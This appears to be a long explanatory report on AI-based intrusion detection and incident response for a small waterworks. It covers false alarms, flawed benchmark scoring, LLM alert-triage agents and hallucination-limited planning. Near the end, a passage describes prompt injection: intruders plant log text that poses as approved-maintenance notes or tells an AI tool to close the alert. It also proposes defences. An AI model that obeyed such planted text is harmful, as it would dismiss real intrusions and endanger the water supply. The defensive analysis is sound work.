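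score = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of errors at one moment, μ is their average in normal operation, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much each error varies and how the errors vary together. If the errors for tower level and mains pressure nearly always move together, an error in only one produces a high score.

Finally, the engineer sets a threshold. *PhaseNet++* (2026) puts it at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so that about 1 per cent of scores from ordinary operation exceed it. The engineer has therefore chosen the 1 per cent false positive rate, which will hold at the plant only as long as the plant behaves as it did when the validation data were recorded.

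### Network traffic and physical readings

A detector can learn from the messages between machines instead of the physical readings. It then tracks which devices communicate with each other, how often, and with which commands.

| Event at the waterworks | Network detector | Physical detector |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder scans for controllers | May flag new connections | Sees nothing, because the pumps run as before |
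| An intruder changes the PLC's password | May flag a rare command | Sees nothing |
| Someone with a stolen vendor account stops the well pump | May see an ordinary command | May flag the falling tower level |
| An intruder raises the chlorine dose slightly | May see an ordinary command | May miss a change within the normal range |
| An intruder replaces the sensor readings with old ones | May flag extra messages | Sees normal readings |
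| A water main bursts | Sees nothing | Raises an alarm, though nobody has attacked |

*CoFacS* (2025) describes a simulation of a complete factory and compares two detectors of each kind. All four could detect commands injected by an attacker, but not all reliably detected a scan that used Modbus, a common protocol for industrial controllers. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) adds that recordings of only the final attack on the process give no evidence that a detector would flag the reconnaissance before it.

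Some systems combine plant and network data. R&D World describes one from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that analyses network traffic together with power measurements at a solar-farm test site in New Mexico.

### One attack minute in a year

The earlier example of 20 attack events among 10,020 was generous to the detector. Suppose instead that it gives a verdict every minute, wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless minutes, and has a 95 per cent chance of flagging the one minute in the year when an attack takes place. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the waterworks should expect about 5,256 false alarms and 0.95 true ones:

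precision = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 5,256) ≈ 0.00018

About one alarm in 5,500 is real. Detecting every attack would hardly improve this, because false alarms so heavily outnumber true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 0.95 false alarms a year, a false positive rate of 0.95 ÷ 525,600, or about 1.8 in a million.

Grouping alarms helps most when the false ones come in runs. If each run lasts 20 minutes, for example while a filter is being cleaned, merging each one into a single incident leaves about 263 incidents a year. If the false alarms are scattered at random, 45 per cent of hours will contain at least one, so merging them by the hour still leaves nearly 4,000 incidents a year. A rule that requires three flagged minutes in a row works better on scattered false alarms. It would leave about one every two years if the errors were independent, but it would remove hardly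 any of the 20-minute runs and would miss the one-minute attack.

Combining evidence from several detectors works best with odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a given minute is the attack minute are 1 to about 525,600. A flag from one detector multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate, 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95, which gives 1 to about 5,500. If a second detector with the same error rates and independent errors also flags that minute, the odds become 1 to 58. A flag from a third such detector would bring them to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of an attack.

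The two detectors' false alarms are difficult to keep independent, because the same harmless event can trigger both. A technician who replaces a pump may cause unusual readings with the new pump and unusual traffic with a laptop. Suppose that, of the minutes the network detector flags, the physical detector also flags 95% of those with a real intrusion and 10% of those without one. Its agreement then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by only 9.5.

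| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, every flagged minute | 5,256 | 95% | 1 in 5,534 |
| One detector, 20-minute runs merged | 263 | 95% | 1 in 278 |
| Both detectors flag the minute, errors independent | 53 | 90% | 1 in 59 |
| Both detectors flag the minute, one false flag in ten shared | 526 | 90% | 1 in 583 |

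The 90 per cent figure applies only to attacks that both detectors can detect. A utility that responded only when both agreed would miss the network scan, so it might instead use agreement to decide which alarms to investigate first.

### How SWaT and WADI flatter a detector

Much of the published research uses recordings from two small research plants, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. SWaT is a six-stage plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *PhaseNet++* describes the SWaT data as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks.

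Attacks make up 12 per cent of SWaT's test data and 5.8 per cent of WADI's, according to *Beyond Sharing* (2023). A detector with the error rates used above, 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, would have a precision of 93 per cent on SWaT and 85 per cent on WADI, compared with 0.02 per cent at the waterworks.

Researchers usually summarise precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Many calculate it after a step called point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) reasonably defends this step by arguing that operators need to know whether the detector caught the event, and that it matters little to them how often the anomaly score crossed the threshold.

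Point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as detected if any one of them is flagged, can give random guesses a high score. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on WADI for a detector that scored each reading at random and flagged 0.17 per cent of them. WADI's test recording has 172,801 readings, about 9,970 of them during attacks. Flagging 0.17 per cent at random would produce about 294 flags, 17 during attacks and 277 outside them, for a precision of about 6 per cent. If the 17 include at least one in every attack, the adjustment counts all 9,970 attack readings as correct detections, and precision rises to 97 per cent.

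*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests calculating precision before the adjustment. The random detector would still get credit for any attack it flagged at least once, but its precision would stay at 6 per cent.

The problem has not gone away. *Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives SWaT results with and without the adjustment, among them these:

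| Detector | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MtsCID | 1.4% | 84.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, a simple older method | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| TSMixer | 78.4% | 94.5% |
| STAGER, the paper's own method | 87.3% | 94.3% |

MtsCID flagged less than 1 per cent of the attack moments, but after adjustment it looks about as good as nearest neighbours. The adjustment also moves TSMixer from well behind STAGER to slightly ahead.

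### Thresholds, splits and too few attacks

Results reported without point adjustment are still not comparable across papers. *CAAD* (2026) reports unadjusted F1 scores between 0.04 and 0.32 for earlier detectors on SWaT, and 0.95 for its own. In the STAGER comparison, eight of nine earlier detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on the same dataset. Even if the two papers compared different detectors, differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. *CAAD*, for example, uses only 30 of SWaT's 51 signals. Researchers also disagree on how many signals WADI has. Some studies use 112 and others 127, while the dataset's documentation gives 125, according to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025).

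The choice of threshold can also give a detector an unfair advantage. *Beyond Sharing* tries every possible threshold on the test data and reports the highest F1. A waterworks can't do this, because it would already have to know which minutes contained attacks.

How researchers split the data also affects the results. *PhaseNet++* uses a test set of 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, so attacks make up about a fifth of it. If the normal windows come from the same seven attack-free days as the training data, the test also leaves out any change in the plant between those days and the attack period.

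A detector that caught all 36 attacks in SWaT could still miss up to 8 per cent of similar attacks, at 95 per cent confidence, according to the formula for failure-free tests. That calculation assumes the attacks are independent and typical of real ones, but researchers devised them for one small plant. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* reports that many recordings lack exact start and end times for attacks, which limits what researchers can learn about detection delay and the number of alarms.

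Newer scoring methods help if researchers don't report only the best of several runs. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 replacements for point-adjusted F1 using detectors with no skill, on six benchmarks that include neither SWaT nor WADI. No replacement was easy to fool with a single random attempt. With the best of three attempts, however, a random detector's affiliation-F1 score came within 10 per cent of the best real detector's on a quarter of the recordings in the main benchmark. Scores based on precision and recall were much harder to inflate this way, because a random detector's precision stays near the share of attack moments in the data. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor how many runs it made to get the published figure.

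It is not clear that complex detectors perform well enough to justify their complexity. Sarfraz and colleagues found that simple methods matched or beat the leading neural networks on the usual benchmarks. One of their baselines only checks whether a reading lies outside the range seen in normal operation, a rule that a plant engineer can read and test. They propose it as the minimum that any advanced detector should beat.

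Training on labelled examples of past anomalies may improve detection more than using a larger model. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, trained a small network on labelled anomalies and tested it on later data. Its average score over five datasets was 54.7, against about 39 for models trained only on normal data. The waterworks' records probably include burst mains and failed pumps but no attacks, so the gain might not extend to detecting intruders.

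### When the plant changes

Shi and colleagues re-tested the outputs of five published detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a newer industrial testbed, without point adjustment. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores, intending to flag 1 per cent of normal operation. On SWaT, four of the five flagged between 78 and 80 per cent of normal operation in the test period, which would mean an active alarm for about 19 hours a day at the waterworks. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal data, flagged 1.3 per cent.

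Shi and colleagues do not identify the physical cause, but the effect is drift, a growing mismatch between a model and the plant it describes. CISA warns that changes to a production process can cause drift. At the waterworks, summer demand may empty the tower faster than at any time in the detector's winter recording, and a new pump may fill it faster. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) describes how changes in trend raise the reconstruction error and so cause false alarms.

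The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the detector. Recalculating the threshold from recent scores was enough for NSIBF, one of the four detectors, which then wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of normal moments and caught 71 per cent of attack moments. With the same adjustment, GDN still wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of normal moments and caught only 16 per cent of attack moments. When Shi and colleagues also updated GDN's estimate of normal errors, it wrongly flagged only 1.3 per cent of normal moments but still missed about two-thirds of attack moments.

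Updating can also make a detector worse at spotting attacks. One SWaT attack lasts ten hours, so a detector that relearns "normal" every hour from the previous 12 hours may gradually accept the attack as normal. Shi and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a random moment during an attack higher than a random normal moment, where 0.5 is chance. Updates lowered GeCo's rate on SWaT from 0.89 to 0.52, even though the procedure paused updates when alarms were frequent. On WADI, updates raised the rate for three detectors by between 0.20 and 0.34.

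Updating only the detectors whose scores had stayed high for long periods gave the best average, 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. But Shi and colleagues had seen the whole recording when they chose which detectors to update. On a set of chemical batch processes, results improved on only 5 of the 17 recordings that their rule selected for an update.

For a small plant, retraining the detector at known times is probably safer than letting it update itself every hour. After replacing a pump, the staff could record a few weeks of operation, check the logs for anything they can't explain, and then approve the new model. Until then, they would have to accept more false alarms or rely on simpler checks.

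### The 95 per cent reported for C2E2

The US Department of Energy started the AI-FORTS research programme in 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, it covers defence against attackers who use AI, AI for cyberdefence, and the protection of AI inside energy systems. In one of its projects, C2E2, Sandia National Laboratories uses language models to help detect and locate attacks on the power grid. *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (US Department of Energy, September 2026) put C2E2's accuracy at 95 per cent.

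Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) describes a system in which a language model prepares data for a conventional machine-learning model, which then decides whether an attack is under way. Engineers describe the grid's components, their connections and their measurements in text, and the language model turns this into clean input. Preparing the data by hand took about two months and led to 85 per cent accuracy, while the new process takes a couple of hours to train and reaches 95 per cent.

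Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes a test behind the team's prize-winning paper. The researchers used a standard computer model of a distribution network, with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles, to simulate a stealthy attack on the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid. The article calls the detection and location of the attack very successful but gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether the 95 per cent figure comes from this test. According to Sandia Lab News, the team still wants to test the system with a utility.

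Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are correct. Neither Sandia nor the department gives a false positive rate, and detectors with very different false positive rates can all be 95 per cent accurate. The last column of the table assumes one verdict a minute.

| Attacks in the test data | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 95% | 0 |
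| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 26,280 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 95% | 52,560 |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0 |

The detector in the bottom row never raises an alarm. A utility would need the false positive rate in normal operation and the number of classifications the system makes per day, possibly one per device per time window, to estimate an alarm rate for C2E2. It would also need to know how many kinds of attack the test included, and whether the test counted a detected attack with the wrong location as an error, to judge missed attacks.

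Simulation alone may not be enough to establish a detector's false-alarm rate. A detector that gives one verdict a minute would have to run for just over three years without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher than 1.8 in a million. A simulation can run faster than real time, but it would have to include the storms, repairs and failing sensors that set off false alarms on a real grid.

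The language model may also introduce errors by corrupting the data before they reach the detector. The department acknowledges that a hallucination could hide a real attack or make one appear where there is none, and says this is the next phase of research. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes two further AI-FORTS projects that address parts of the problem. GANDALF builds on C2E2 and is meant to measure hallucinations, and STAISYS will test AI in simulated energy systems under attack.

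### How many alarms the staff can handle

The hypothetical detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate would raise about 14 false alarms a day at the waterworks. If each took 15 minutes to rule out, that would take three and a half hours a day, or about 1,300 hours a year. After several thousand false alarms, an operator might well dismiss a real one. CISA warns that false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further human error, unnecessary shutdowns and safety incidents.

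Alarm-management standards for process plants, such as ISA-18.2, use "alarm" only for conditions that require a timely response from the operator. A flag with a 1 in 5,500 chance of being an attack hardly meets that definition. The waterworks could send such flags to whoever investigates security alerts instead of showing them on the operator's screen, where they would compete for attention with a high chlorine reading. If the system automatically isolated a controller after every flag, the same errors would cause 14 interruptions a day.

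A utility can also work out the highest false positive rate it can accept from the number of alarms its staff can investigate. If they can investigate two false alarms a week, a detector that gives one verdict a minute must have a false positive rate of no more than about 0.02 per cent. Setting a threshold for that rate takes far more data than SWaT's seven days of normal operation. Only two of the 10,080 minutes in a week would lie above the threshold, so a single unusual afternoon could move it considerably.

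## Investigating alerts and planning the response

Most alerts from an intrusion detector are false, but someone has to investigate them to find the real ones. Larger organisations give this work to a security operations centre, where first-line analysts either close an alert or escalate it to a more experienced colleague. Language models suit the work in some ways, because they can read logs in many formats and explain their conclusions in plain language. But they can also dismiss an alert about a real attack as harmless, and nobody may look at it again.

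### One alert at the waterworks

Suppose someone logs in to the waterworks' remote-access gateway at 3 a.m. with the pump vendor's account. The gateway raises an alert, and an AI agent has to find out whether it was really the vendor. The errors in the table are invented, but each is typical of the step where it occurs.

| Step | Possible error | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Gather logs | The agent searches the wrong hour and finds nothing | The saved query shows the wrong time |
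| Look up threat reports | It cites an attacker's address that appears in no report | A program searches the cited report for the address |
| Form a hypothesis | It blames a group from a recent advisory because that group also used vendor accounts | An analyst asks what else would explain the login |
| Rate severity | It rates the alert low because the gateway is an office computer | The network plan shows a route from the gateway to the PLC |
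| Close or escalate | It closes a real intrusion as vendor maintenance | Someone rechecks closed alerts, or a pump stops |
| Propose steps | It recommends isolating the PLC while the tower is nearly empty | An operator reads the plan before anyone acts on it |

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow for the early steps of an investigation, in which several language models query the logs and add context to the alert. The workflow is not fully autonomous.

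An invented address is the easiest of these errors to catch because a program can search for it. A wrong attribution is harder to disprove, but it may do little harm at first, since the waterworks would block the login whoever was behind it. Wrongly closing the alert is the most dangerous error because it ends the investigation, whereas a wrongly escalated alert still reaches an analyst.

### Attacks closed as harmless

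*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity on an office network and took 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of which belonged to an attack. For each alert, an agent had to decide which logs to search, then close or escalate the alert. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

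The simplest approach, which allowed up to three searches and one verdict, did best but still closed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. A majority vote over three separate investigations closed 54.2 per cent. The worst approach, which had the model write and answer questions to check its verdict, closed 70.2 per cent. This self-check corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

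Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. In one approach, the agent closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one returned a record. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched the wrong hour. The agents also put no more effort into the cases they closed than into those they escalated.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA based on these findings. One model gathers evidence and issues a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. It may close an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search was thorough enough. On the same alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

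The drop in missed attacks seems to come mainly from how AIDA's first model gathers and weighs evidence, and the debate between models probably explains little of it. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first model working alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The challenge and the final decision reduced false escalations from five to one. In the main test, the third model overturned 31 of the first model's verdicts, all of them decisions to escalate harmless alerts. The first model's work uses less than a fifth as much computing as the full system.

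At the error rates from the main test, AIDA would cut the waterworks detector's false alarms from 5,256 a year to about 62, and its true alarms from 0.95 a year to 0.92. That is roughly one alert a week instead of 14 a day. At about 11 cents per alert, AIDA would cost less than $600 a year.

But these error rates may not hold at the waterworks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from noisy scans of a web server. The other five came from a different kind of scan and from attempts to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. A single login with a stolen vendor account has little in common with a noisy web scan. The developers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, but at 95 per cent confidence the true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.

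The team ran each approach only once per alert in the main test, so the results do not show how often a verdict would change on a second run. Detection also depended heavily on the model. In the smaller test, AIDA caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but only 5 with the similarly small Llama 3.1 8B.

### Harmless activity reported as an attack

Other tests found the opposite tendency. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on detailed records of program activity on Windows and Linux computers. One task was to decide whether the records showed an attack. Another was to find lateral movement, an intruder's steps from one computer to the next. At the waterworks, this would include the step from the gateway to the operator's computer. The table gives results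 for the part of the benchmark that uses public DARPA data.

| Model | Attack scenarios recognised | Harmless log sections flagged | Lateral movements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 3 of 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) | 1 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) | 7 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) | 6 of 19 |

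Recognising five attacks out of five is weak evidence of reliability, since at 95 per cent confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 45 per cent. The evidence of false alarms is stronger, and unusual file names or bursts of activity seem to have caused many of them. When the models recognised an attack, their explanations were usually accurate. Rewording the instructions improved some models' results and worsened others'.

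The two studies used different models, but the contrast is probably also partly due to the set-up. Anand and colleagues gave the models the relevant records, while Tsegai and colleagues made the agents search for them. An agent that finds nothing tends to close the case, while a model given hundreds of log lines can nearly always find something odd. A utility therefore cannot tell just from knowing which model it uses which error will be more common in its own set-up.

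An agent can also reach the right verdict without investigating anything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls it alert parroting when an agent restates the alert without finding new evidence. For example, "Suspicious login on a vendor account at an unusual hour" sounds like a finding, but the gateway had already reported it. The benchmark therefore assumes that no security incident took place unless the agent supplies concrete evidence beyond the alert. Its 794 test cases come from 129 incident patterns, so they are not independent.

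Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) tested in *ExCyTIn-Bench* whether an agent can follow a chain of evidence. They linked related events in 57 tables of Microsoft security logs and generated 7,542 questions, in which the agent is given one event and must find another connected to it. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on incident analysis, including decisions about alerts, and concluded that their reasoning and reliability still needed to improve.

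### How well models read substation data

All of these tests use IT data. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on digital substations, where a power grid's equipment transforms the voltage and circuit breakers can cut off a line. Devices in these substations exchange measurements and commands under the IEC 61850 standard. The benchmark has 30 tasks on configuration files, 30 on recorded network traffic and 21 on a live, simulated device. Each model attempted them with ordinary command-line programs and with special tools for the substation protocols. The table gives average success rates.

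| Model | Configuration files: without → with tools | Recorded traffic: without → with tools | Live device: without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% → 95% | 85% → 93% | 60% → 98% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% → 97% | 90% → 87% | 26% → 82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86% → 97% | 75% → 87% | 31% → 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% → 96% | 77% → 83% | 48% → 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% → 79% | 23% → 33% | 40% → 57% |

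An investigator would mostly need the first two kinds of task, such as finding an unauthorised change between two versions of a configuration file. Most models did this well with the right tools. They had more trouble matching a device across two traffic recordings, which an investigator often has to do to work out which relay sent a suspicious command. The smaller models often lost track of the device.

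Keppler and colleagues report overall success rates of 58.1 per cent without the tools and 77.8 per cent with them, but the five models' combined scores average about 65 and 83 per cent, so the exact figures are uncertain. Both sets of figures support the finding that suitable tools help a great deal. The researchers also describe changing a live device's settings as a weakness, even though GPT-5.1 succeeded in 98 per cent of the live tasks with the tools. They averaged the results over three runs and warn that the scores can vary with the instructions and the model version. Real relays running their manufacturers' software might also behave differently from the simulated device, and a waterworks would probably use other protocols.

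### Analysts with and without the tool

These benchmarks test models without the analysts who would use them. Anand and colleagues cite two studies of models assisting analysts, by Kramer and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues. The studies found benefits for analysts, but also limitations that varied with the model and the stage of the response. Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts would use AIDA's records, or whether the records would save them work.

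Vendors advertise investigations that take minutes instead of hours. These figures are the vendors' own claims unless someone independent has repeated the measurement, and they are hard to interpret without the number of missed attacks. Speed is easy to achieve, since AIDA needs about 13 seconds per alert and a program that closed every alert without reading it would be even faster. The time an analyst spends checking the answer is also part of the investigation time.

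In a small trial, a utility or its security contractor could have analysts investigate recorded alerts with known causes, a random half with the tool and the rest without it, and compare missed attacks, false escalations and minutes spent. The alerts should include some that the tool is known to get wrong, because an analyst who relies on a fluent summary may repeat its mistake.

### A planner that can abstain

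Suppose the vendor tells the waterworks that none of its staff logged in that night. The waterworks now needs a plan to contain the intrusion, establish its extent, preserve evidence, shut the intruder out, close the way in and restore normal service. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, describe a method for writing such a plan one action at a time:

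1. The language model proposes several candidate actions, such as blocking the vendor's account, disconnecting the gateway or copying its logs.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts how much longer the recovery would take after that action.
3. A program calculates how closely the predictions agree. If they agree closely enough, it chooses the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery.
4. Otherwise the program abstains. It has the action it would have chosen tested in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the system, or assessed by an expert. It then adds the result to the prompt, and the model proposes new candidates.

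The program measures agreement with a consistency score between 0 and 1:

λ = exp(−(β ÷ N) × sum of (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ is the predicted remaining time after candidate i, and T̄ is the average prediction. The constant β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. Hammar and colleagues use three candidates and β = 0.9, and their program abstains if λ is 0.9 or lower.

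| Predicted remaining actions | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 11, 11 | 1 | Chooses an action |
| 10, 10, 11 | 0.82 | Abstains |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.55 | Abstains |
| 5, 60, 120 | about 0 | Abstains |

The last two rows are examples from the paper, which presents the third row as a case of similar estimates. Even this case fails the threshold used in the experiments. If the predictions are whole numbers, they pass only if all three are equal.

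The score compares the predictions, not the actions. If the model predicts six more actions whether the gateway is disconnected or left connected, the two proposals count as perfectly consistent. The model might also be wrong about all three candidates in the same way, just as models in the two-answer experiment sometimes repeated the same false answer.

### How the threshold limits hallucinated actions

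In this method, an action is hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time to complete the recovery, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. An example is installing a patch for a flaw that does not exist. To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidate actions from which the program would have chosen a hallucinated one. They checked the actions by hand and calculated λ for each set.

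Let κ be the highest acceptable chance that such a set gets through, and n the number of sets collected. The researchers sort the n scores from lowest to highest and place the threshold at the score with this rank:

rank = (n + 1) × (1 − κ), rounded up

For n = 100 and κ = 0.05, the rank is 96. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution as the 100 collected ones, and all are independent, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it ranks above the 96th collected score is 5 in 101, just under 5 per cent. The proof works with any consistency score, but one that separates hallucinated actions from good ones poorly would make the program reject many good actions too.

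A low κ requires many examples. To match the chlorine trip's figure of 0.005, the researchers would need at least 199 hand-checked hallucinations. With fewer, the program would have to abstain every time. The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. If each set had 100 examples, about one set in 20 would by chance produce a threshold that lets through roughly 9 per cent or more.

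κ limits how often a hallucinated action is accepted, although the paper calls it a limit on the hallucination probability. It does not limit the share of accepted actions that are hallucinated, which also depends on how many of the proposals are hallucinated. Suppose the program accepts half of the good proposals and 5 per cent of the hallucinated ones. If 200 of 1,000 proposals are hallucinated, it accepts 10 of them and 400 good ones, so 2.4 per cent of the accepted actions are hallucinated. If 800 are hallucinated, it accepts 40 of them and 100 good ones, and the share rises to 29 per cent.

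The limit also applies only to a single round. Each time the program abstains and tries again, another hallucinated action could get through. Feedback in the prompt may make later rounds unlike the calibration cases.

A second proof shows that the model will eventually settle on the best action if it chooses each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given the evidence so far, and if the feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of progress. The experiments used written feedback, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, but the model came close to the best action after about eight rounds of feedback.

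### Recovery times and the earlier method

The researchers tested the method on 25 recorded incidents from four public datasets and repeated the evaluation five times. Recovery took 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. They measured recovery time as the number of actions in the plan, so the result does not show how many minutes a utility would save. Abstention lowered the average hallucination probability from 6 to 2 per cent. If errors were independent, about one 12-action plan in five would still contain a hallucinated action.

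The same three researchers, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, published a simpler method the year before in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025). They trained a relatively small model on 68,000 incidents with matching responses. Before the model plans a response, a program looks up identifiers from the logs, such as the number of a known flaw, in current threat reports. The model then proposes three actions, simulates the rest of the recovery after each, and chooses the action with the shortest simulated recovery.

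| | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Specially trained DeepSeek-R1-14B | Specially trained DeepSeek-R1-14B |
| If the predictions disagree | Still chooses an action | Abstains and asks for feedback |
| Guarantee depends mainly on | Accurate predictions of what each action will do | New cases that resemble the calibration cases |
| Average recovery time | 13.46 actions | 12.02 actions |

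The 2025 paper also reports that recovery time rose to 25.68 actions without the special training, 20.87 without the simulated recoveries and 14.68 without the threat reports. Looking up threat reports therefore helped only modestly in this test. The plans failed to restore the system in 3.0 per cent of cases, which is not clearly better than Gemini's 3.3 per cent given the variation between repeats.

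Under the earlier guarantee, the planner will choose a good candidate if there is at least one and the model's predictions are accurate enough. The accuracy requirement is very strict. Suppose the longest expected recovery is 13 actions, both in reality and in the model's prediction, and every good action shortens the expected recovery by one. For the guarantee to hold, the model's probabilities for what happens next would have to differ from the true ones by a total of less than 0.003.

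The second part concerns the chance that all N candidates are hallucinated, which is hᴺ if each is hallucinated independently with probability h. The researchers estimated h from 30 sampled actions. At 99 per cent confidence, their formula adds a margin of 28 percentage points to the estimate. If three of the 30 actions were hallucinated, h could be as high as 38 per cent. With N = 3, all the candidates would then be hallucinated in up to 5 per cent of cases.

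In the experiment, the hallucination rate fell as the number of candidates grew, but much more slowly than hᴺ. Hammar and colleagues think this is because they ran only three simulations per candidate, too few to fully meet the first condition.

The 2026 guarantee is more useful in practice because it doesn't require the model to predict accurately. However, someone must collect examples of hallucinations for the utility's own systems, and the utility needs either a digital twin or an expert who can answer during an incident. A small waterworks may have neither overnight. Both papers present their methods as support for a human operator, and the earlier one recommends that people check the actions in most cases before carrying them out.

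### Unfamiliar attacks and misleading log entries

The calibration incidents came from Windows and Linux servers. An intruder who changes the program in a PLC could cause the model to make quite different errors, and the 5 per cent limit does not bound how often those would get through. The waterworks would need examples from PLCs, gateways and pumps, not more server incidents. It would also have to repeat the calibration after replacing the model or making large changes to the network.

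The definition of a hallucination also leaves out physical harm. Disconnecting the PLC might be the fastest way to contain an intruder, so it would count as a good action even if the town's water tower then ran dry. Hammar and colleagues note that users can add constraints, such as keeping a service available, but someone who knows the plant has to write them.

Attackers can also write text that the model will read, because logs record usernames, web addresses and other details supplied by whoever connects. An intruder might choose a username that reads like a note about approved maintenance, or include a sentence telling an AI tool to close the alert. A conventional program would store this text without interpreting it, but a language model may treat it as evidence or even as an instruction.

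Agreement between candidates is a poor defence because all of them come from the same log. If the false maintenance note misleads the model, the model may predict a quick recovery for every candidate, and λ will be high. The calibration cases do not protect against this unless they include similar deception. In AIDA, the challenger and the final judge also read the evidence that the first model collected, so the same note could mislead all three. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence the evidence, and Anand and colleagues state that they did not test attacks designed to evade language models.

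The waterworks can reduce this risk by letting no one close an alert without at least one piece of evidence that the intruder could not have written. For the 3 a.m. login, this might be a work order from before that night or a phone call to the vendor on a number already on file. The waterworks can also test the tool by adding misleading notes to copies of old alerts and counting how many verdicts change.

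## Letting AI act on a live control system

If the operator on call lives half an hour from the waterworks, an intruder who logs in through a vendor's account at 3 a.m. may reach the PLC before the operator arrives. An AI agent with the right permissions could disable the account within seconds. But it could also be wrong about the intruder, or choose a remedy that does more harm than the intruder would, and its action would take effect before anyone had reviewed it.

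### Six actions and their consequences

The table lists six possible responses at the waterworks, roughly in order of the harm a wrong one could do. The third column shows how long each response can usually wait before the delay causes harm.

| Action | How to undo it | Time available | Harm if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a ticket | Close the ticket | Hours | Someone loses a few minutes |
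| Block an outside address | Delete the rule | Minutes | The vendor or a distant sensor loses its connection |
| Disable an account | Restore it, if another administrator can still log in | Minutes | The operator on call cannot log in during a fault |
| Isolate a network segment | Reconnect it and check every device, perhaps on site | Minutes to hours | Staff lose sight of the pumps, and controllers lose readings they need |
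| Change a setpoint | Restore the old value, though water already dosed stays as it is | Minutes for chlorine, hours for the tower level | A wrong dose, an overflow or an empty tower |
| Trip equipment | Restart it by hand after checks | Seconds | Loss of supply or disinfection, and possible damage from the sudden stop |

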